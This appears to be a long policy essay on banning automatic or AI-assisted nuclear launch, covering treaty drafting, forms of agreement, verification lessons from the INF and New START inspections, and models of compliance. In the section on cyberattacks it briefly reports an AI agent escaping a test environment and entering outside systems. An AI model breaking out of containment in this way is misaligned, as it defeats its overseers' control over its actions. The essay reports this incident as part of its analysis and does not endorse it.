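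The same fear encourages automation, because a government that expects to lose its communications early in a war has a reason to let a machine or a distant officer launch without further orders. Such a system can make an attack on communications more dangerous. A cyberattack alone could have met one of Perimeter's three conditions, loss of contact with the leadership, and could be enough to trigger an automatic strike under North Korea's law. In a 2018 policy document quoted by the Deep Cuts Commission, the United States also included attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems among those that could bring a nuclear response.

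Countries have already attacked targets connected with nuclear forces. AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, according to Su and colleagues. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister later said Pakistan's armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead.

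### A ban on attacking nuclear command

In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, China and Russia commit not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018). A group of American and Chinese experts discussed cyber threats to these systems in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021). Su and colleagues report that experts from the two countries also worried that a third party might attack to provoke a war.

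*Attacking the Brain* (Iore, 2025) argues for a treaty because no agreement now protects these systems. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement is a partial exception. It forbids interfering with command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, but it covers only forces operating near each other in peacetime and does not clearly apply to spying.

The NTI proposal would ban spying on protected systems as well as damaging them, because someone who finds an intruder's code may not be able to tell whether it is meant for spying or for damage. The United States and Russia would define which systems were off limits, separate nuclear from conventional systems where possible, and refuse to help anyone else interfere with the protected systems. Officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons would have to approve any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear forces.

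The main objection is that many of these systems also serve conventional forces. A general fighting a war would be reluctant to spare a satellite that was guiding the enemy's aircraft. If the two sides drew up a list of protected systems, each would be tempted to add its most valuable conventional ones. In a December 2025 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson point out that governments do not officially identify many of their nuclear command satellites. They propose a political commitment not to target such satellites, but expect China to see it as favouring the United States, which has the most of them. China might accept it as part of a package that also restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons.

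The approval rule best answers this objection because it does not depend on an agreed list. A president who had to approve an operation personally would probably ask whether its target supported nuclear forces. The rule could stop a cyber unit from causing a nuclear crisis without the president's knowledge, but it would not prevent a deliberate attack.

A ban would also make interference with warning systems a stronger sign of a planned nuclear attack. Suppose an enemy planning such an attack would interfere 90 per cent of the time, and that without a ban, spies and conventional forces also interfere in 10 per cent of crises where nobody plans one. If both sides respected a ban, only third parties would interfere in those crises, and the 10 per cent would fall to, say, 1 per cent.

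| Chance of attack before the interference | After it, without a ban | After it, with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |

The ban makes interference unconnected with a nuclear attack ten times rarer, but much more alarming when it happens. If leaders would strike once the chance of attack passed 20 per cent, the ban would help in the more serious crisis by preventing most of the incidents that could mislead them, but in the milder crisis it could lead them to strike over an incident they would otherwise have tolerated. A ban therefore needs a channel through which the other government can quickly deny responsibility and help find the culprit.

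An AI could begin an intrusion without an order from any government, and a ban on government operations would not prevent that. Gryazin mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in 2026 and got into outside systems, though he stresses that this does not show that an AI could penetrate nuclear command.

### Drafting a clause

Most calls for a ban on machine launch authority are only a sentence long. A treaty would need wording that still worked when a government looked for a way around it. A first draft might read:

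> No party shall operate a system that launches a nuclear weapon without a human decision.

A rule that a human must make the decision to launch forbids a fully automatic launcher that is always on. But if a leader switches on the same launcher during a crisis, the government can say that switching it on was the human decision. The rule also allows a semi-automatic network like Perimeter, because duty officers send the final order, even if their instructions leave them no choice. It also allows a leader to approve a machine's recommendation within a minute.

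The second draft specifies when the person must decide, and that the decision must be a real choice:

> No party shall possess a system that can launch a nuclear weapon without an order for that launch, given after the event that prompts it by an authorised person who is free not to give it.

The clause now prohibits the automatic launcher even if a leader switched it on, because the leader acted before the attack. Changing "operate" to "possess" also rules out a system that stays switched off until a crisis. The clause also covers a case described by Lawfare, in which a weapon fires by itself after a person has locked in the target, because that person has not ordered the launch at the moment it happens.

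Russia's semi-automatic network would comply with the clause only if its duty officers may refuse to launch. Russia could perhaps comply by changing only their instructions, but this would make retaliation less certain, and the network is meant to make it certain. The clause might also be a problem for Britain, where each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. If a letter orders retaliation, the commander is not free to refuse, so the clause could forbid this arrangement even though no machine makes a decision. The prime minister could solve this by permitting the commander to retaliate instead of ordering it.

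The hurried leader still passes, having given the order after the warning and been free to refuse. Closing that gap takes a further sentence:

> If the order responds to a warning of nuclear attack, that person must first receive separate reports from two independent sensors and have five minutes to consider them.

The opening condition is needed because some countries reserve the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion, which would produce no missile warning to confirm. Without the condition, the sentence would accidentally ban that policy, and those countries would refuse to sign.

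The five-minute wait would be the hardest part to accept. It would fit into Blair's timeline for a missile attack from Russia, but a missile from a nearby submarine could land while the president was still waiting. The United States would have to give up launching on warning in such cases, which successive administrations have refused to do. Between India and Pakistan, a missile's entire flight could take less than five minutes.

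| System | First draft | Second draft | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launcher, always on | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Automatic launcher, switched on in a crisis | Arguably allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Semi-automatic network with duty officers | Allowed | Allowed if they may refuse | Allowed if they may refuse and also have the reports and the time |
| Leader who approves a machine's advice within a minute | Allowed | Allowed | Banned after a missile warning |
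| Main cost to governments | Very little | Less certain retaliation | No launch on warning against the nearest missiles |

Even under the last version, a leader could receive both reports, wait five minutes and then approve whatever the machine had recommended without thinking about it. That version also does not cover a leader who orders a pre-emptive strike because of a forecast, since there would be no missile warning. The added sentence would be better as a separate article that countries could accept later, so that a dispute over launch on warning would not prevent agreement on the automatic launcher.

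### Who could join, and how quickly

A treaty among all nine nuclear-armed states would be the most comprehensive, but Israel and North Korea would be unusually difficult to include. Israel does not admit having nuclear weapons. North Korea would have to change its law, and other governments might refuse to sign anything that seemed to recognise it as a legitimate nuclear power.

One solution is to open the treaty to every country, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with their 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Israel could join that treaty without disclosing whether it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them joined too. The 1963 treaty also shows that countries can agree on a simple ban quickly when their leaders want one. After years of stalled talks, negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks, and it took effect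 that October. But agreement was easier because the treaty did not require inspectors and the Cuban missile crisis had made leaders more willing to negotiate.

Countries without nuclear weapons might again object that a rule about human control seems to legitimise nuclear use by humans. Su and colleagues report that the United States removed the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI for this reason. A treaty could state that it does not approve of any use, as the 2025 UN resolution does for disarmament. It should also take effect without waiting for all nine states, or any one of them could block it.

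An agreement between the United States, Russia and China would cover about nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. It could be an executive agreement, which would not need a vote in the US Senate. Trump said at the start of the Shenzhen summit that the three countries could "lessen the risk that those weapons will ever be used", according to Kang. But The Korea Times reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks, and Russia was reportedly cautious about formal limits on AI. A three-power agreement would also leave out India and Pakistan.

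The Future of Life Institute would include Britain and France, begin with a joint political declaration, and later extend the rules to all nuclear-armed states. Kimball is wary of relying on talks among the five because their forces and strategies differ so much that the talks could become an excuse for doing nothing. He says that at the 2026 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five insisted on removing every passage that committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. He wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China at once. The United States and China might reach a short agreement sooner than the larger groups, since they have already accepted one sentence on human control.

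Parallel declarations would be the fastest option, because each leader could issue one without waiting for the others. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) asks every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its own safeguards, which would not require "any negotiation, treaty, or verification". A former Pakistani army chief, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, and two Chinese experts signed it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already made some pledge of human control, so they could replace their different wordings with a common one.

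If one country promised to keep machines from starting a nuclear war, its rivals might not follow. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not. Governments can also withdraw political declarations easily, though they could make this harder by stating publicly that they intend to be legally bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed no treaty on the matter.

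The table gives rough estimates of the time each form would take once the governments involved wanted an agreement.

| Form | Who could join | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to every country | Eight nuclear-armed states in principle, North Korea with difficulty | Several years | One powerful government can hold it up |
| Three-power executive agreement | United States, Russia and China | One or two years | Leaves out India and Pakistan |
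| US–China agreement | United States and China | Months | Leaves out Russia |
| Parallel declarations | Any country, though Israel would have to stay silent or speak in general terms | Weeks | Easy to withdraw unless a government says it is bound |

Governments can pursue more than one form of agreement. Gryazin expects treaty negotiations to take time and wants confidence-building measures to proceed alongside them. The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for nuclear command systems as another alternative to a treaty.

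The best form for a commitment depends on what it obliges a country to do. A country that bans its own automatic launcher or checks AI warnings against separate sensors is safer even if its rivals do nothing, so it can start with a unilateral declaration. Notice of malfunctions takes at least two countries, because one has to receive the other's notice. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems also needs a partner, since few governments would spare an enemy's satellites while the enemy remained free to attack theirs.

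## Whether compliance could be checked: lessons of the INF and New START inspections

A country that joined a ban on automatic launch would want to know whether its rivals were complying. For years, Washington and Moscow could check each other's compliance with missile treaties through inspections. In the 1987 INF Treaty they gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and in New START, signed in 2010, they limited their long-range weapons. Under both treaties, officers from each country visited the other's bases and counted or measured what they found. Both treaties have since ended, though not because the inspections failed. Launch software would be much harder to inspect than missiles.

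### One warhead or three

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to move SS-25s into some of the old SS-20 bases. The SS-25 travelled on a truck inside a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that such a canister might hide an SS-20.

The two governments agreed to tell permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring neutrons. Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which escape through the missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, one for each type of missile, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results. At later inspections,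 the Americans measured each canister from the outside. If the reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If it was not, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The Americans could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading.

Under the INF Treaty, the host country had little time to hide anything because it had to get the inspectors to the site within nine hours. A team of up to ten people could stay for 24 hours. Both countries used their full quota of 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years.

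The detector showed the Americans whether a canister held one warhead or three but revealed almost nothing else, so they did not learn how the warheads worked. Sandia Lab News, published by the American laboratory that designed the detector, reports that inspectors later used the equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

### How New START checked a declaration

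New START allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so inspectors needed to know how many warheads each missile carried. The two governments exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons, and notified each other of changes. They could check some of this data by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with the satellites.

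The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, who wrote that the treaty did not need telemetry to confirm compliance. Some senators had insisted on it because it had been so important under START.

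Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts opened its front end and put a soft cover over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. They compared the total with the number listed for that missile, which the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes as a deterrent to loading extra warheads. Russia had 35 sites to inspect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so the Americans could make about one visit a year for every two sites.

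The inspectors only had to test the Russian list often and unpredictably enough to make a false entry risky; they did not have to find every warhead in Russia. Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation under the INF Treaty, START and New START combined.

### What an inspector would look for in a computer

Most of these methods have some counterpart for launch software, but the counterparts provide weaker evidence.

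| Method for missiles | Nearest counterpart for launch software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of weapons and where they are | List of launch centres, computers and program versions | The owner can leave a computer off the list |
| Notice when a weapon moves | Notice of every software update | Nobody outside would see a secret update |
| Telemetry from test flights | Records from launch exercises | The owner can edit the records |
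| Counting covered warheads | Comparing a program's digital fingerprint with an approved version | The comparison is good only for that moment |
| Measuring neutrons | None | Code gives off nothing to measure |

A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a program. Any change to the program produces a different number, so inspectors could confirm that a computer held the approved version without reading the code again. But experts from both sides would first have to examine the approved version, and someone could rig the computer to display the approved version's number while running a different program.

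The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. A warhead gives off neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to, but a computer that can launch missiles may look exactly like one that schedules their maintenance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast the INF measurements, which any trained expert could repeat, with tests of AI, none of which yet gives results that all experts would accept. Reading the code would not be enough if the system used machine learning because, as Lin explains, such a system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. Lin calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable", because satellites cannot see the work and a government could easily disguise what its code was for.

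Lin's conclusion seems too strong for the simplest ban. To find out whether a machine can launch a missile, an inspector only has to check whether anything connects it to the launch equipment, and cables and switches can be inspected without knowing what the machine's code is for. The conclusion is more convincing for rules on warning and advice, where the computer has a legitimate connection to the officers and the inspector would need to know what information it gives them.

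Past arms control supports this distinction to some extent. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Governments have managed to control long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few uses. They have almost never controlled technologies that are hard to recognise and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this group a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

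A warning program that also serves conventional forces probably belongs there. A program that only sends launch orders is just as hard to recognise, but its single use makes it more like nuclear materials, for which countries have accepted intrusive inspections. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear power station is far less sensitive than a launch centre.

### Inspecting 5 launch centres out of 45

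Suppose a country has 45 launch centres and has secretly altered the software in one so that a machine can launch without a person. Suppose also that inspectors choose five centres at random and always recognise altered software, which is a generous assumption. Their chance of finding the altered centre is 5 in 45, or about 11 per cent.

If the country has altered ten centres, 35 are clean. The chance that all five visits are to clean centres is 35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41, or 27 per cent, so the inspectors have a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one altered centre. The table also shows the results for 18 visits, the annual total under New START.

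| Altered centres | Chance of finding one in 5 visits | Chance of finding one in 18 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 2 | 21% | 65% |
| 5 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 73% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 96% | Over 99% |

Random visits suit a missile treaty because a country usually has to hide many missiles to gain much by cheating. One hidden SS-20 would hardly have changed the balance of power, and hiding enough to matter would have risked discovery. With launch software, one altered computer may be enough, especially one in a central war room that can fire missiles over the network. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft or diversion of the most sensitive material. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding one altered launch centre, inspectors would have to visit 41 of the 45.

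If the altered program stays in place, the inspectors' chances of finding it grow with time. With five random visits a year, they would be more likely than not to have found it after six years. But a government could keep the approved version in all 45 centres and send out the altered one over the network during a crisis. Every figure in the table would then fall to zero, since there would be nothing to find during a visit. A government that had already installed the altered version could restore the approved one while the inspectors were travelling from the airport. The 1994 promise by the United States and Russia not to aim missiles at each other had the same weakness.

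One remedy is for the owner to store the launch program in a chip that nobody can rewrite and lock the chip in a cabinet with a tamper-proof seal. Anyone changing the program would then have to break the seal at each centre. Repairs would be slower, because the owner could no longer correct a dangerous fault over the network.

Inspectors also can't tell from a seal whether there is a second computer elsewhere. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while a secret weapons programme went on in neighbouring buildings. The inspectors were following their agreement, under which they checked the sites on Iraq's list.

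### Why openness can make a country less safe

A government might refuse inspections even if it had nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control agreement requires inspections that reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage. Where no level of openness meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming, even if both would prefer a deal.

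After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed his weapons programmes and organised his personal security. Recordings of his meetings show that he feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had banned weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

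The INF negotiations show how a better inspection method can resolve the conflict between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet officers in its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to only one missile plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both governments accepted that risk.

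Coe and Vaynman also express the temptation to cheat as a formula. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, an agreement without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses if the rival finds out. *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying.

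A slow missile programme might have a 10 per cent chance of success each year, a 30 per cent chance of detection and a cost of 1. If *S* is 10 and *G* is 20, the left side is 3.7 and the right side is 1, so cheating is not worthwhile. For launch software, the chance of success might be 90 per cent, the chance of detection 5 per cent and the cost close to zero. With the same *S* and *G*, the left side is about 9 and the right side is 18, so cheating is worthwhile.

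Even this result overstates how well the agreement would hold, because Coe and Vaynman assume that the rival learns at once when the attempt succeeds. A launch program could go unnoticed for years after it was finished. The cheater would then lose *S* only if the rival caught the project beforehand, and the left side would shrink to 0.05. In that case, the agreement would hold only if cheating gained little.

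Inspections would make violations easier to detect, but in a launch centre they could also help an attacker. An inspector who learned how orders reach the missiles might discover how to block them. In Schelling's model, being able to block orders makes a surprise attack more valuable, so a smaller fear of being attacked is enough to make each side strike first. Inspections could therefore make a deliberate attack more likely even if they made an automatic launch less likely.

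Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a country was complying. This might work for counting seals, but governments would worry about who else received the inspectors' notes. The United States reportedly used the UN inspection team in Iraq to gather its own intelligence.

### Evidence that a person really decided

Even a complete record of a launch exercise might not show who had made the decision. The computer could record that an officer received a recommendation, entered a code and approved the launch. The entry would look the same whether the officer had weighed the evidence or had approved every recommendation for years without reading it.

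Some records would help inspectors. If they showed that officers typically took four seconds to approve a launch, the officers could not have checked much. Inspectors could also read the standing orders to see whether officers may refuse, as the draft clause on human control would require. But they could not easily learn how refusing affects an officer's career.

A government could test its officers with deliberately wrong recommendations and share the results. But a rival would have reason to doubt those results, because the government being checked would choose the officers, write the scenarios and know which answers would look good.

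### Why monitoring chips would not be enough

Baker is more hopeful than Lin about checking agreements on AI. He bases this on nuclear arms control, where the strongest inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure. He thinks careful preparation could reduce most foreseeable problems with AI to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

Baker's argument concerns the training of very large AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips in big data centres. Those chips are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors could account for them much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, and each chip could contain a tamper-evident record of its activity. Baker estimates that inspections might cost about as much as those for nuclear materials, or less. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022. But engineers would first have to work out how to check the chips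 without exposing companies' secrets.

A program that launches missiles needs far less computing power than this. The Soviet Union built Perimeter with the electronics of the early 1980s, and a simple rule such as "launch if contact is lost and the sensors register explosions" could run on almost any processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware checks for AI agreements, deliberately leaves out ordinary processors. A language model that advised a president would need more powerful chips, but far fewer than training it took. The armed forces could also use a copy of a model that a company had trained openly for civilian customers.

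So Baker and Lin do not really contradict each other. Chip monitoring might one day enforce a limit on how powerful AI models become, but it could not show whether one of those models, or a much simpler program, was connected to a missile. Baker acknowledges that his method cannot deal with every important danger from AI.

Baker's history of inspections is more useful here than his technical proposal. Governments accepted strong inspections only after trying weaker ones. Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before they let each other near their long-range ones, and the IAEA started with research reactors. Inspections of nuclear command might likewise begin with something modest, such as letting foreign officers see one disconnected switch. But a weak system may give countries another reason to cheat. Baker notes that if each thinks the other can easily get away with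 cheating, each may cheat first to avoid being left behind.

### Demonstrations, switches and informants

A government could show foreign officers how its launch procedure works, with the codes and locations concealed. Missile treaties included similar demonstrations, in which one side displayed a weapon so that the other would recognise it later. The visitors might watch a simulated warning reach the duty officers and see that nothing went to the missiles until someone entered a code. This would prove that the country had a procedure involving people, but not that it had no other way to launch.

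Explaining a safeguard to another country can also reveal sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation with other nuclear powers on safety technology. The study found that transferring more complex devices required more trust, because each side risked revealing such information.

Observing a real exercise would be somewhat better, especially if the visitors could introduce a surprise, such as cutting off one sensor. They could time the officers and see whether anyone questioned the warning. But outsiders can watch an exercise closely without understanding it. American intelligence tracked both rockets in the 1984 test of Perimeter and saw nothing unusual, because it could not tell how the launch order had been given.

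Physical switches are the most promising of these methods. If the only line between the warning computers and the launch equipment ran through a switch that a person had to close by hand, inspectors could examine and seal the switch without seeing any code. The line would stay disconnected even if someone later replaced the software. Bailey and Barish thought it virtually impossible to verify switch positions in missile silos. Command centres would pose a further problem, because nuclear command networks have many separate cables and radio links so that they can survive an attack. Any one of these might bypass the switch, and a government would be reluctant to show a rival all of them. Inspectors would not be able to check submarines at sea at all.

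Secret intelligence can find things that a government left off its list. Baker concludes that the IAEA could hardly find undeclared nuclear sites without tips from national intelligence agencies. A spy or an intercepted message might reveal an order for automatic launch equipment, or a test that went wrong. Such evidence is hard to use, because publishing it can expose the source, and a rival can dismiss an accusation made without proof.

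People who work on a secret system may also reveal it. An automatic launcher needs programmers, technicians and officers to test it, and any of them might talk. If the chance that someone did were 5 per cent each year, the chance of exposure would reach about 40 per cent after ten years. Former insiders told Blair how Perimeter worked, though only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on a different danger from AI, combines protection for whistleblowers with national intelligence and "challenge inspections" of any site that another member suspects.

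Whistleblowers are much more likely to come forward in the United States, Britain or France than in North Korea. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find arms control easier with one another. When an open country has an agreement with a closed one, the closed country gets better information, so an agreement that relied mainly on informants would reassure Moscow and Beijing more than Washington.

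### What happened when the missile treaties broke down

Detecting a violation does not stop it. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. The right to inspect had ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, so the accusation rested on US intelligence. Russia denied it. No court or police force could compel Russia to destroy the missile, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States withdrew in 2019, which left both countries free to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

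New START's inspections ended before its limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying that the country could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and NATO were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges. Both sides nevertheless said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

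New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate when China was building up its forces. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

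These cases are discouraging for a treaty on launch software, because inspections depend on good relations, which a crisis destroys. Russia shut out the inspectors when mistrust was at its worst and their reports would have been most valuable. Satellites could still watch Russia's silos and submarines after 2023, but inspectors might be the only source of information about software. If so, a country whose inspectors were shut out would know almost nothing about the other side's launch software.

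A country also needs time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. The agreement can last only while each country has enough time to react if the other secretly resumes development. In Gan's main example, at the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. Growing computing power shortens this time, and after about 19 months it is too short for the agreement to hold.

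A government that had already built and hidden an automatic launcher could switch it on in minutes, leaving other countries no time to respond. It is also unclear what a good response would be. A country that falls behind in missiles can build more, but building a second automatic launcher would not make the first one safer.

### When a ban enforces itself

Governments may comply with an unenforceable agreement if cheating would hurt them. Whether cheating would hurt them depends mostly on how much they fear losing the ability to give orders.

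Suppose two countries have agreed not to build automatic launchers, and keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each. Because a launcher might start a war by accident, it lowers its owner's payoff by 2 and the rival's by 4. It also benefits its owner by making retaliation more certain if an attack kills the leaders. That benefit is small for a country with a secure command system and large for one that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the countries.

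| How safe is its command? | Neither cheats | Only it cheats | Only the rival cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (benefit of a launcher: 1) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Less safe if the rival cheats (benefit: 1, or 3 if the rival has one) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| In grave danger (benefit: 4) | 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

A country with a safe command system does best to keep the ban whatever its rival does, because keeping it gives the better outcome in both cases (10 rather than 9, and 6 rather than 5). The ban then holds without inspectors. For the same reason, it can make sense for a country to limit itself without a treaty.

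In the middle row, the country wants to keep the ban if its rival does and to cheat if its rival cheats. It should comply if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be complying. Inspections are most useful here, and they do not have to be perfect. A few sealed switches and an observed exercise could raise a government's confidence in its rival's compliance from 40 to 60 per cent.

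If the command system is in grave danger, cheating is better by 2 points whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore cheat and end up with 8 points each instead of 10. To prevent this, the expected penalty for cheating would have to be greater than 2 points. With an 11 per cent chance of detection, as in the example of five inspected launch centres, the penalty would have to be more than 18 points, nearly twice the value of the agreement. With 18 inspections and a 40 per cent chance, it would have to be more than 5. Countries have actually punished cheating by ending the treaty, which here would lower the cheating country's score by only 4 points, from 12 to 8.

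The figures are invented. Real leaders would also consider their reputation and future agreements, though a leader who expects to die within the hour is unlikely to give those much weight.

Reducing the fear may therefore be more effective than adding inspections. Mobile command posts, more submarines at sea and a ban on attacking nuclear command systems would make a launcher less valuable to its owner. In the bottom row, reducing the launcher's benefit from 4 to below 2 would make compliance the better choice even without inspections. A government could make some of these changes alone, but its rival would have to agree not to attack its command system. The changes would also have to come well before a crisis, because a government that expects to be in the bottom row one day has a reason to build the launcher in peacetime and keep it switched off.
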